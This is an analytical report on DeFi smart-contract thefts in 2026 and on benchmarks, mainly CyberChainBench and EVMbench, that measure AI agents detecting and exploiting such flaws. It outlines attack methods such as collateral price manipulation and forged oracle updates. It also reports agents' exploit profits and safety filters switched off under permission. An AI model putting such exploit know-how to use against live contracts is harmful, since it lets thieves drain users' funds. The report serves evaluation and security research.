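Moonwell, a lender, lost about $8.7 million in August 2026. White explains in *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year* that someone pushed up the price of MAMO, a thinly traded token that Moonwell accepted as collateral, and borrowed other assets against it. Moonwell was left with the overvalued tokens. It had wrongly assumed that it could sell the collateral at MAMO's quoted price. A reviewer would have had to compare Moonwell's borrowing limits with the depth of MAMO's market, which is not in the code. Market depth can also change after an audit, so a limit that was safe when it was reviewed could become dangerous within a month.

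White lists two earlier "oracle" attacks on Moonwell, for $3.7 million in November 2025 and $1.78 million in February 2026, and a $1 million governance attack in March. "Oracle" could mean either that an attacker moved a real price or that Moonwell had a faulty feed, so readers need the post-mortem to know what skill an attack took.

The oracle attack on Ostium, a trading platform, required computer intrusion more than financial reasoning. In July 2026 an attacker took $23.75 million from the vault that backs the platform's trades. According to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026), the attacker had compromised the off-chain systems that supply Ostium's prices and made illegitimate price reports pass as valid. Someone reviewing the contract could have noted how much it depended on those systems, but could not have found the break-in by reading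 its code, so a benchmark built from contract code cannot test for it.

Hydration, a DeFi blockchain in the Polkadot network, lost about $2.23 million in early December 2026. In *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, White attributes the loss to a forged price update that appeared to come through Wormhole, a service that carries data between blockchains. Hydration then valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars and lent against it. On this early account, the failed assumption was that any update Hydration accepted must be genuine. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to connect the code that receives prices with the code that verifies them.

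The forged price was so implausible that a simple limit on sudden changes might have stopped the loan. Finding a missing limit or an incomplete sender check takes little knowledge of markets. Hydration therefore looks shallower than Moonwell in economic terms, even though both are classed as oracle attacks and both left a lender holding overvalued collateral.

| Attack | Loss | Form | Place | Steps | Economic reasoning |
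|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bZx, first attack, 2020 | about $350,000 | new then, known now | lender and outside exchange | several | yes |
| Beanstalk, 2022 | $182 million | rare | voting rules | several | yes, about incentives |
| Euler, 2023 | $197 million | missing update in an unusual function | one function, judged against debts recorded elsewhere | several | yes, about accounts |
| Balancer, 2025 | over $100 million | known | one calculation | many | yes |
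| Ostium, 2026 | $23.75 million | known | outside the contracts | unclear | little |
| Moonwell, August 2026 | $8.7 million | known | lender and token market | few | yes |
| Hydration, 2026 | $2.23 million | known | handling of incoming prices | few | little |

These ratings are judgements based on published accounts, and a detailed post-mortem could change some of them, especially Hydration's. Familiarity changes more over time than the other three properties that make a bug shallow. The first bZx attack combined things few people had considered together. By 2026 it was a standard example, and a language model's training data would have included many descriptions of it. An agent that finds a bZx-style flaw today has therefore done something easier than the attacker did in 2020, even if the code is the same.

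Except for Balancer, the harder attacks required little advanced mathematics. Beanstalk and Euler required someone to look at an ordinary function and imagine an odd use for it, which was voting without caring about the project in Beanstalk's case and giving money away for profit in Euler's.

### What attackers hit in 2026

Incident counts don't suggest that attackers have abandoned price manipulation. In Kou and Shen's data, it accounts for 30 of the 146 attacks from 2026 (up to October), or 21%, compared with 18% in 2025 and 12% in 2024. Some attacks in each year have no label, and volunteers may prefer to reconstruct interesting cases, so small differences between years mean little. Immunefi's low figure for 2025 measures money lost, and many of these attacks were small.

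Other flaws in 2026 involved neither a loan nor a false price. In October an attacker drew about $1 million twice from a lending pool on the Avalanche blockchain. SlowMist, a security firm that keeps a public database of incidents, attributes this to settlement logic that treated a scheduled repayment as received when the date changed. A reviewer could find the mistake only by knowing that a payment can be due without having arrived. White reports that in early December a bug in the blockchain ApeChain let an attacker duplicate a token balance and take almost $10 million. The bug arose from an interaction between a feature that pays yield and the deletion of a contract.

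The largest losses came from compromised keys and access rather than flaws in contract code. Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026) reports that the security firm CertiK counted more than $1.3 billion in losses across 344 incidents in the first half of the year. Wallet compromises caused over $444 million of that in 33 incidents. Hacken found that 88.3% of the $764 million stolen in the second quarter came from compromised keys, signers and infrastructure, mostly in two attacks linked to North Korea, on Drift and KelpDAO. Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million in April. The company said the attackers took over its administrative powers and did not exploit any flaw in its contracts, according to The Hacker News' *Drift Loses $285 Million in Durable Nonce Social Engineering Attack* (2026).

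Among the incidents that did involve code, CertiK noticed more attacks on older contracts. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 73 code vulnerabilities in contracts that had been in use for at least a year, compared with 45 in all of 2025, so the rate more than tripled.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, identified $36.7 million stolen from projects that had never published verified source code. Anyone can still read such a contract's bytecode, the low-level instructions that the network runs, but it takes a person a long time to understand.

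Most of that money, $26.2 million by Chainalysis's count, came from a single theft in January from Truebit, which provides computing services for blockchain projects. The Record gives a figure of $26.44 million, from security firms that tracked the coins. The flaw was an integer overflow in a price that the contract calculated. It was mostly shallow by the properties used here, although some analysts described it as a pricing-logic flaw, which sounds deep. Integer overflow is among the oldest kinds of bug in programming, this one was confined to a single calculation, and newer versions of Solidity catch such overflows automatically. The contract was more than five years old and used an earlier version. The flaw probably went unexploited for so long because the contract took effort to read.

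### Whether attackers used AI

If AI had made it easy to search for flaws, one would expect attacks to involve old contracts, unpublished code and familiar flaws. In DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*, Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn argues that AI "does not need to invent novel vulnerability classes" to do more damage, because it can look for known flaws in contracts that were never worth a skilled person's time. Urrutia considers Truebit a likely example, and other researchers have speculated the same, but nobody has confirmed it.

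There is little direct evidence that attackers use AI. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken told DL News that his firm sees identical attempts against many contracts at once, with attackers probing thousands within minutes. This indicates automation, but Ajayi says it is consistent with either scripts or AI agents. Blockchain transactions don't record how an attack was devised, and Natalie Newson of CertiK told Cointelegraph that it can be difficult to prove whether an attacker used AI. She therefore relies on changes in attackers' behaviour, such as the turn to older contracts.

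Newson's inference is reasonable, though other causes could contribute. The number of old contracts grows every year, and attackers copy one another once a type of target proves profitable. Neither seems enough to triple the rate so quickly. Either better conventional scanning tools or a change in how thoroughly CertiK looks for such cases might be enough.

Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) cites TRM Labs, a blockchain forensics firm, as saying that the groups behind two thefts in April appeared to have used AI to choose targets and design exploits. The thefts totaled almost $600 million, and from the dates and amounts they must be Drift and KelpDAO. TRM Labs inferred the use of AI from a leap in the attackers' sophistication. Even if that is correct, the Drift attackers targeted people and administrative powers, so the Drift theft is not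 evidence that AI can find deep flaws in contracts.

CertiK, Hacken and Halborn sell audits and other security services, and TRM Labs and Chainalysis sell tools for tracing stolen money, so fear of AI-armed thieves is good for all of these firms' business. In May, Manuel Aráoz, who co-founded the security company OpenZeppelin, went further than any of them. Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer* reports that he now considers all of DeFi unsafe because of advances in coding agents, and has privately told friends and family to withdraw their money.

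The sceptics have interests too. Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the cryptocurrency investor Dragonfly, called the fear of an AI hacking wave a false alarm. He pointed out that monthly losses were lower in 2026 than before, even including April, and that the median theft was shrinking. But a shrinking median would also follow from Urrutia's argument, since cheap searches make small contracts worth robbing. In any case, the decline began too early for AI agents to be the main cause. Immunefi's median loss per incident had already fallen from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025.

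## Whether scores on easy cases predict scores on hard ones

Benchmarks are better evidence of what AI agents can do than thefts are, because researchers choose the cases and record what the agents did. Few benchmarks classify flaws by depth, but some sort their cases into easy, medium and hard tiers, usually by how much work the exploit takes. A hard case doesn't always involve a deep flaw, but these tiers come closest to a direct test of whether success on shallow bugs predicts success on deep flaws.

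"Predict" can mean three different things:

- across models: agents that score higher on easy cases also score higher on hard ones;
- within a model: an agent's easy score implies a particular hard score, give or take a few points;
- over time: a rise in easy scores from one generation of models to the next signals a rise in hard scores.

Agents' scores on easy cases can predict how they rank on hard ones without predicting their scores there. A firm choosing between two auditing agents only needs the ranking. A developer that has promised stronger safeguards once its model can exploit deep flaws needs to know the model's score on hard cases, and also the trend if it hopes for advance notice.

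### One ability or several

Exam designers relate ability to difficulty with a method called item response theory. In its simplest form, a single number describes each test-taker:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the agent's ability and b is the difficulty of the case, on the same scale. The slope a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability increases relative to difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. An agent succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, almost always when its ability is much higher, and almost never when it is much lower.

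Suppose that a is 1, easy cases have a difficulty of 0 and hard cases have a difficulty of 2. The formula then gives these chances of success:

| Ability θ | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |

If agents worked like this, easy scores would predict hard scores in all three senses. Agents would rank the same on both kinds of case, and anyone could work out θ from the easy score and use it to calculate the hard one. Both scores would also rise over time, but the easy score would rise first. As ability goes from −2 to 0, the easy score gains 38 points and the hard score 10. From 2 to 4, the easy score gains 10 and the hard score 38. Easy scores would therefore give early warning of gains on hard cases, but they would flatten near 100% while hard scores were still climbing fast.

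Researchers can also test the formula without knowing any agent's ability, θ. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal exp(a(θ − b)). If easy and hard cases have the same slope, a, then dividing an agent's odds on easy cases by its odds on hard ones cancels θ and leaves exp(a(b_hard − b_easy)). This ratio should be the same for every agent, and in the example it is about 7.4.

The main alternative gives each agent several abilities. With two, the formula becomes:

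P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Here θ₁ might be skill at reading and writing contract code, and θ₂ skill at reasoning about prices and incentives. The weights a₁ and a₂ measure how much a case depends on each skill, and d is its overall difficulty. If easy cases need no economic reasoning, their a₂ is zero and easy scores don't measure θ₂, so two agents could tie on easy cases and differ widely on hard ones.

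Scores on easy cases might still rank such agents well, as long as developers improve both skills together. The ranking would become unreliable if a developer trained heavily on one skill and neglected the other. In this version of the formula, enough coding skill can also make up for poor economic reasoning. But many attacks fail completely if one step is wrong, so actual scores on hard cases could be lower than the formula implies.

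### What benchmark scores have in common

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the one-ability formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model one ability and each benchmark one difficulty and one slope. On average, the formula explained 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% for those with more than 40.

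That is a good fit for such a simple formula, and the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model and that they assumed one for simplicity. Because they used average scores for whole benchmarks, their result doesn't show whether the hardest cases within a benchmark follow the same curve as the rest. None of the benchmarks covers smart contracts.

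Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a related method on another collection of scores and attributed about half the variation to one general component. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and several of its staff worked on the Rosetta Stone study.) A second, much weaker component combined strength on agent tasks with weakness in vision and mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because it matched Anthropic's models so closely.

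Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. One deep ability may underlie all tasks, so that improving it makes a model better at all of them. Or the pattern may be contingent, with developers improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. For smart contracts, if the deep explanation is right, a model that gets better at simple bugs should also get better at economic flaws without special effort, whereas if the contingent one is right, that depends on what its developer chose to train it on.

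Some evidence on training supports the contingent view. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted the questions in six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, which they estimated from the answers of thousands of models. They then trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were largest in neighbouring groups and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, sometimes until the trained model did worse than the untrained one. The trained models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might transfer more of what they learn.

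A dominant factor can also be misleading as evidence of a general ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such factors often reflect model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a mix of large and small models will produce a general factor whatever abilities underlie it.

The range of models has a similar effect. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings. It cautions that benchmarks covering a wide span of release dates tend to agree more, because models built years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. That kind of agreement doesn't help anyone compare this year's best models.

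*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (ADeLe Team, 2025) raises the most serious objection for deep flaws. If most models in a sample lack an ability, their scores on it hardly vary, and factor analysis cannot detect it. An ability to exploit deep flaws could therefore be quite separate from general coding skill and still not show up in the data until some models acquired it.

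The ADeLe Team defines the abilities in advance. Its method rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities, builds a profile of each model from its results, and compares the two to predict whether the model will succeed. The researchers measured these predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success was rated more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. For 15 models, the method scored 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.73 to 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. *Beyond Scores* (2026) also profiled models on several abilities, and reached 0.77 to 0.81 when it used results on one mathematics benchmark to predict answers on another. Both results suggest that a detailed profile carries over to new material fairly well, but neither study tested a jump from easy cases to much harder ones.

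Smart contract work is closer to software engineering than to exam questions. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) applied the one-ability formula to coding agents, with θ as the sum of one number for the model and another for the scaffold. The formula reached an AUC of about 0.91 on two demanding benchmarks, but this overstates its accuracy because the researchers had fitted it to the same results. When they held back a whole benchmark and estimated the difficulty of its tasks from their content, the best AUCs fell to 0.70 and 0.74. One number per agent thus describes known coding results quite well, but the method was weaker at judging how hard a task would be before any agent had tried it.

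### A benchmark with difficulty tiers

In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on real smart contract thefts and published the scores by tier. They started from 690 reconstructions in DeFiHackLabs, the collection Kou and Shen also used, and kept 541 after removing duplicates and incidents they could not resolve. The thefts took place from 2020 to 2026 on nine blockchains, mainly BNB Chain (48%) and Ethereum (41%). The median attacker made $49,000, but a few very large thefts raise the mean to $2.1 million.

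Each case has one root cause. Accounting errors are the most common (32%), followed by price manipulation (23%), access control (18%), unchecked inputs (17%) and reentrancy (9%). Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, filled in the details of each case. The researchers then checked all 541 cases by hand and corrected 141 inconsistencies in the type or location of the flaw.

The benchmark has three tasks. In detection, which covers all 541 cases, the agent starts from a contract's address and gets credit only if it correctly names both the type of flaw and the function that needs repair. In exploitation, which covers 200 cases, the agent writes an attack and runs it on a fork from the time of the theft. The score is the agent's profit as a share of the original thief's, capped at 100%, so an average of 40% can include partial successes. In patching, which covers 94 cases, the agent must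 rewrite the contract so that the original attack fails and legitimate transactions still work. For exploits and patches, agents can test and revise their work for 30 minutes, and their best attempt counts.

To set the tiers, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read a working exploit for each case and judge its complexity:

- easy (42% of cases): a single-step exploit that takes under 30 minutes to write, such as one for a missing access check;
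- medium (47%): several steps across DeFi services, often with a flash loan, taking 30 minutes to two hours;
- hard (11%): a complex chain of actions across several projects, taking more than two hours.

They tested ten combinations of model and scaffold, and switched off safety filters where they had permission. GPT-5.5 scored highest overall in detection (37.5%) and exploitation (43.7%). Its exploits on the 200 forks would have been worth $57.4 million, at a cost of $2.39 per case. The scores by tier, in percent, were as follows.

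| Model and scaffold | Detection, easy | Detection, medium | Detection, hard | Exploitation, easy | Exploitation, medium | Exploitation, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 36.2 | 34.1 | 26.2 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 25.9 |
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 36.2 | 28.6 | 23.0 | 39.1 | 42.7 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 43.2 | 34.9 | 27.9 | 39.8 | 50.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 40.4 | 29.4 | 18.0 | 40.0 | 47.6 | 30.7 |
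| GPT-5.2, Codex | 25.8 | 13.7 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 14.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 44.1 | 36.9 | 19.7 | 26.3 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenCode | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.5 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 22.5 | 14.9 | 6.6 | 32.9 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, OpenCode | 7.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 13.2 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6, OpenCode | 9.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

In detection, all ten configurations did worse at each step from easy to hard cases, but in exploitation only four did. Huang and colleagues' statement that every model's performance declines steadily with difficulty is therefore true only of detection. Both Claude models and the two newer GPT models exploited medium cases more successfully than easy ones, with GPT-5.5 showing the largest gap, almost 11 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 did worst at exploiting medium cases and slightly better on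 hard ones.

Patching was harder still. Four configurations tied for the best score on hard cases, at 11.1%. The percentages are consistent with 18 hard patching cases, so each of the four repaired two.

### What the easy scores predicted

The calculations here are this reference's own, from the scores in the table above.

Across models, easy scores predicted hard ones fairly well. The correlation was about 0.89 for detection and 0.77 for exploitation, so easy scores account for about 80% of the variation in hard detection scores and 59% of the variation in hard exploitation scores. But with only ten configurations, the usual 95% interval for the exploitation correlation runs from about 0.27 to 0.94, and even that is too narrow because it treats models from the same developer as independent.

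Much of the correlation comes from the gap between weak and strong models, which is consistent with Epoch AI's caution about wide ranges. Among the five configurations with the best easy detection scores, the correlation disappears (about −0.2). Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most easy flaws, at 44.1% compared with 36.2% for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 detected more of the hard ones. A buyer could have used easy scores to rule out Kimi-K2.6, but they would not have helped much in choosing among the leaders.

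A model's score on easy cases is a poor predictor of its score on hard ones. Five of the ten configurations scored between 39.1% and 41.8% on exploiting easy cases, but their scores on hard cases ranged from 13.0% to 33.2%. A straight line fitted to all ten configurations predicts a hard score of 24% to 26% for each of the five, which is about 11 points too high for Opus 4.6 and 9 points too low for GPT-5.5.

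The one-ability formula fits these five no better. It implies the same ratio of easy odds to hard odds for all of them, but the ratio is 1.3 for GPT-5.5, 4.3 for Opus 4.6, and between 1.5 and 2.1 for the other three. This is a rough check, because the scores are shares of profit instead of plain successes, and each tier mixes cases of different difficulty.

Chance could also explain much of the spread. If the 200 exploitation cases have the same mix of tiers as the full set, only about 22 are hard. Each hard case then counts for about 4.5 percentage points, and the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 is only four to five cases. Two equally able agents could easily differ by that much, so the table doesn't establish that Opus 4.6 is worse at hard exploits. Still, someone who knew only that an agent scored 40% on the easy cases couldn't have predicted whether its measured hard score would be nearer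 13% or 33%.

The detection scores are based on more cases. The published percentages are consistent with 61 hard cases, of which GPT-5.5 solved 17, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12 and GPT-5.4 11. Here too, the models' hard scores differed noticeably even though their easy scores were within four points of one another, but a difference of five or six cases isn't conclusive either.

Easy and hard exploitation scores both rose in later models, but the hard score rose more. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the easy score rose from 24.7% to 39.8%, and the hard score rose from zero to 33.2%. A change from no profit to a third of the available profit is unlikely to be luck, even with only 22 cases. Nearly all of that change happened between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The next model in the table after GPT-5.2 made money on complex attacks, so it would have been a mistake to infer a barrier between simple bugs and complex attacks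 from GPT-5.2's scores alone.

The easy exploitation score then barely changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, going from 40.0% to 39.8%, while the medium score gained 2.9 points and the hard score 2.5. The hard gain is only about half a case, so it may mean nothing. The two Claude models differ more. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the easy score rose by 2.7 points while the hard score roughly doubled, from 13.0% to 25.9%. In detection, those two models had identical easy scores, and Opus 4.7 found two more hard flaws. None of these comparisons is strong evidence on its own, but in all of them the hard score improved while the easy score changed little or not at all.

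Under the one-ability formula, easy scores should flatten only as they approach 100%, but five configurations from three developers all stopped near 40%. Something other than ordinary difficulty may be causing the failures on the remaining easy cases. For instance, about a fifth of the contracts in the full set have no published source code, and some profits may be hard to match within 30 minutes. Huang and colleagues do not break down the failures on easy cases, so the cause is unknown.

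One could add a ceiling c to the formula:

P(success) = c / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Setting c near 0.4 for easy cases reproduces the plateau. But GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on medium cases, so the ceiling for medium cases would have to be higher, which is odd if the easy cases are really easier. Whatever the reason, an easy score that has stopped rising well short of 100% doesn't show that progress on hard cases has stopped too.

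An overall average can hide different trends on easy and hard cases. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted questions by difficulty and found that, on some tasks, scores on easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions as models grew. The average stayed flat while the two trends cancelled out, then rose sharply once both scores began to improve.

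### Whether the tiers measure depth

CyberChainBench sets its difficulty tiers by how long an exploit takes to write for someone who already knows the answer. This mostly captures the number of steps, which is one of the four properties that make a bug shallow, and takes little account of the other three. Several audits missed the one-line error in Redacted Cartel's code, but an error like it could count as easy because the exploit is short. A routine flash-loan attack on a pool price would count as medium, although many published examples are now available to learn from.

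The best agents may have done better on medium cases than on easy ones partly because some multi-step attacks are familiar. Flash-loan attacks take several steps, but many follow the same outline, so a model that knows the outline can reuse it. An easy case may need only one step, but that step may be specific to the contract. This is a guess, and only results for individual cases could test it.

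CyberChainBench's difficulty labels, which GPT-5.4 assigned, may be wrong. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked several models to rate the difficulty of reading and writing questions from a college admission test. Students' results had already shown how hard each question was. GPT-5.4 rated 92% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones as easy. Older and weaker models made this mistake less often. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause is a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that finds a question easy cannot tell that others would struggle with it.

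The same bias appears in programming. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o labelled 321 of 385 hard programming problems as easy. GPT-5.4 had more help rating difficulty in CyberChainBench, where it saw a working exploit and had time limits to calibrate against, and it placed more cases in the medium tier than in the easy one. But if it still rated even a modest share of the harder cases as easy, that would lower the easy tier's scores, narrow the gap between the tiers and help to explain the plateau near 40%.

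Better raters might not be enough, because cases that are hard for people are often not the ones that are hard for models. Kordi and colleagues compared their measured difficulties with human measures of difficulty such as school grade, question length and number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were close to zero. The number of steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 in another. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions about Indian financial regulation, which annotators had labelled easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily with difficulty for only three of twelve models, compared with four of ten in CyberChainBench's exploitation task.

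The time people need to complete a task may be a better measure of difficulty than these. Ge and colleagues cite research in which a task's measured difficulty for AI models rose with the logarithm of that time. CyberChainBench's tiers also use time, but a model estimated it, and nobody timed people doing the tasks. Kordi and colleagues avoid human judgement by ranking questions according to which models solved them, and the ranking also held for newer models that weren't used to create it. That method needs results from many more agents than the ten in CyberChainBench.

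The exploitation task also removes much of the difficulty of deep flaws, because agents learn the type of flaw and the function that contains it before they begin. Huang and colleagues did this to measure skill at writing exploits separately from skill at finding bugs. The hint helps little with a missing access check, which would be fairly obvious once the agent read the function. For a flaw that depends on how several contracts interact, finding the right function may take most of the effort. The hints therefore probably raise hard scores more than easy ones, and GPT-5.5's 33.2% does not measure its success rate on complex flaws that it has to find for itself.

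Agents don't get those hints in detection, the task in which scores fell with each harder tier for every configuration. This is surprising, since the tiers are meant to measure how hard an exploit is to write. One likely reason is that a complex attack passes through many functions, only one of which counts as the right answer. The scoring also makes detection harder. The most common mistake was to label an accounting error as price manipulation, and the researchers accept that the boundary between the two is ambiguous. An agent that understood a flaw but chose the wrong label of the two got no credit. If such flaws are more common in the harder tiers, part of the decline is due to the labels rather than the agents' understanding.

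Finally, nearly every attack in the set fits in a single transaction, because DeFiHackLabs reproduces each theft as a single test. This leaves out governance attacks that must wait for a vote and manipulations of oracles that respond only after a delay. In those cases, an attacker has to plan across time, cannot rely on a failed attempt being undone, and may have to allow for what other traders do in the meantime. Even a perfect score on the hard tier would be no evidence about how an agent handles such attacks.

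## From audit-contest bugs to real incidents

Huang and colleagues compared easy and hard cases from the same collection of thefts. Another test of prediction is whether agents' scores on one collection hold up on another. EVMbench consists mostly of flaws that auditors reported in contests. Within weeks of its release in February 2026, Peng and colleagues ran some of the same models on flaws that thieves had exploited.

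### EVMbench's tasks and headline results

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) explains how the benchmark scores detection, patching and exploitation. An agent's detection score is the share of known flaws it reports. A patch must stop the known attack without breaking anything else. To score exploitation, a program replays the agent's transactions and checks whether the money moved. Besides cases from Code4rena contests, the benchmark includes a few from the security review of Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments.

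According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, GPT-5.3-Codex had the best scores for exploitation (72%) and patching (41.5%) when EVMbench launched, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best for detection (45.6%). Progress had been fast, as Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* reports an exploitation rate of under 20% for the top models when work on the benchmark began.

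The exploitation score covers only 24 selected flaws, while the detection score covers all 120. Alpin Yukseloglu of Paradigm, who helped create EVMbench, said in the Bankless podcast interview *AI Now Finds 70% of Smart Contract Exploits* (2026) that GPT-5.3-Codex would have found over 70% of the critical bugs that human auditors found. That figure is its exploitation score on the 24 flaws. In the detection test, where agents had to search all the code and list its flaws, even the best agent missed more than half of the known flaws.

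EVMbench concludes that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". If that is right, an agent that gets better at finding deep flaws will soon be able to exploit them too. The main evidence is an experiment in which hints raised GPT-5.2's exploitation score from 62.5% to 95.8%. But Peng and colleagues report that a hint about which mechanism was broken raised the score only to 76.4%, which weakens the argument. The rest of the gain came with additional "grading-level" hints, which presumably described what the grader would check. For patching, the mechanism hint alone raised the score to 90.2%, so the conclusion is much better supported for repair than for attack.

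Detection scores may also understate what agents can find. OpenAI notes that agents sometimes stopped after reporting one issue instead of auditing the rest of the code. In the exploitation tasks, they had an explicit goal and a reason to keep trying.

OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark is easier than the real world in some respects. Many widely used contracts have had far more scrutiny than contest code. The exploitation tasks run on a new, nearly empty blockchain instead of a fork of an existing one, and sometimes use stand-ins for the outside contracts that a project depends on. They also leave out attacks that require precise timing or more than one blockchain. These simplifications probably matter little for a missing access check, but a flaw that depends on how much liquidity a real pool holds, or on how another project behaves, may be absent from the tasks.

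### Published answers and disputed ones

The most common objection to EVMbench is contamination, meaning that models may have been trained on the test cases or their answers. About 36 of the 40 codebases come from contests that ended before August 2025, and the auditors' findings are public. OpenZeppelin (2026) gives training cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so both models could have been trained on most of the answers. Agents had no web access during the test, and the developers added a marker string to the benchmark's files so that future training runs can exclude them, but neither step removes what a model has already learned.

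Yukseloglu told Bankless that the team avoided this problem by choosing bugs from after the knowledge cutoff. That doesn't fit the dates for the highest-scoring models. Yukseloglu may have been thinking of an older model's cutoff, since the contests that Peng and colleagues name go back to January 2024.

Neither OpenZeppelin nor Peng and colleagues measured how much the models remembered of the contest findings. The results suggest that exposure to them wasn't enough on its own for models to detect the bugs. Three tasks from 2024 contests had average detection rates of 4% across the 26 configurations that Peng and colleagues tested, even though the findings were probably public well before the models' training ended. Memory may have helped more with other tasks, but its effect would be hard to separate from skill at recognising familiar bugs, because models learn that skill partly from findings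 like these.

OpenZeppelin also disputes part of the answer key. Its researchers reviewed only the audits dated after August 2025, which the models were least likely to have seen. They concluded that at least four flaws listed as high severity, all from Tempo, were not exploitable.

| Claimed flaw | Why OpenZeppelin says the attack fails |
|---|---|
| Reentrancy lets a depositor withdraw too much | Each nested withdrawal still reduces the depositor's balance, and an overdraft undoes the whole transaction |
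| A signed payment voucher can be reused on another network | The signature is valid on only one network |
| A subtraction below zero lets someone empty a payment channel | This version of Solidity stops the transaction when that happens |
| Cancelling an order twice earns two refunds | The first cancellation erases a record that the second one needs |

Each of these looks like a familiar, shallow bug, but an agent that reads further will see that something else in the code makes it harmless. If OpenZeppelin is right, an agent gets a point for wrongly reporting the pattern and nothing for reading carefully enough to dismiss it. Errors of this type favour the habits that work on shallow bugs over those needed to find deep flaws.

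Four items out of 120 can change a detection score by at most 3.3 percentage points. That could reorder the middle of the table, where 11 of the 26 configurations in the re-evaluation scored between 25.0% and 29.2%, but it couldn't have changed the leader, which was 10 points ahead.

Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have replied publicly. OpenAI's announcement now gives 117 vulnerabilities instead of 120, and an exploitation score of 71.0% instead of 72.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex, without explaining the changes. Removing one of the 24 exploitation flaws, if GPT-5.3-Codex had solved it, would produce the new score (17.33 points out of 24 becomes 16.33 out of 23). OpenZeppelin's review may have prompted the revision, but that is only a guess, because the review disputed four items and OpenAI removed three.

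OpenZeppelin sells security audits and was preparing its own AI tools when it published the review, so it had a commercial reason to criticize a rival benchmark. But its four objections are specific enough for any Solidity developer to check.

### The same models on recent thefts

Zhou, one of the three researchers behind the re-evaluation, co-founded BlockSec, which sells audits, and Peng did the work as an intern there. In The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026), Zhou recommends that humans and AI audit together, a conclusion that suits BlockSec's business interests. The team published its scripts and data, so others can check the results.

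The researchers first repeated EVMbench's tests with more agents. They ran 26 configurations on detection and 15 on exploitation, using models from four families and the three scaffolds described earlier. The top detection score barely changed, with Opus 4.6 finding 47.5% of the flaws. The exploitation results changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 61.1%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored at most 49.7%, far below the 72.2% that its developer had reported using the same scaffold.

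That gap of more than 20 points has no clear explanation. Peng and colleagues reached all the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter. They cite research that found some third-party services supply different models from the ones they advertise, and they could not rule out that this happened to them. They also ran most configurations only once, and scores on 24 flaws can vary a lot from run to run. Whatever the cause, it could have lowered scores in their other tests too.

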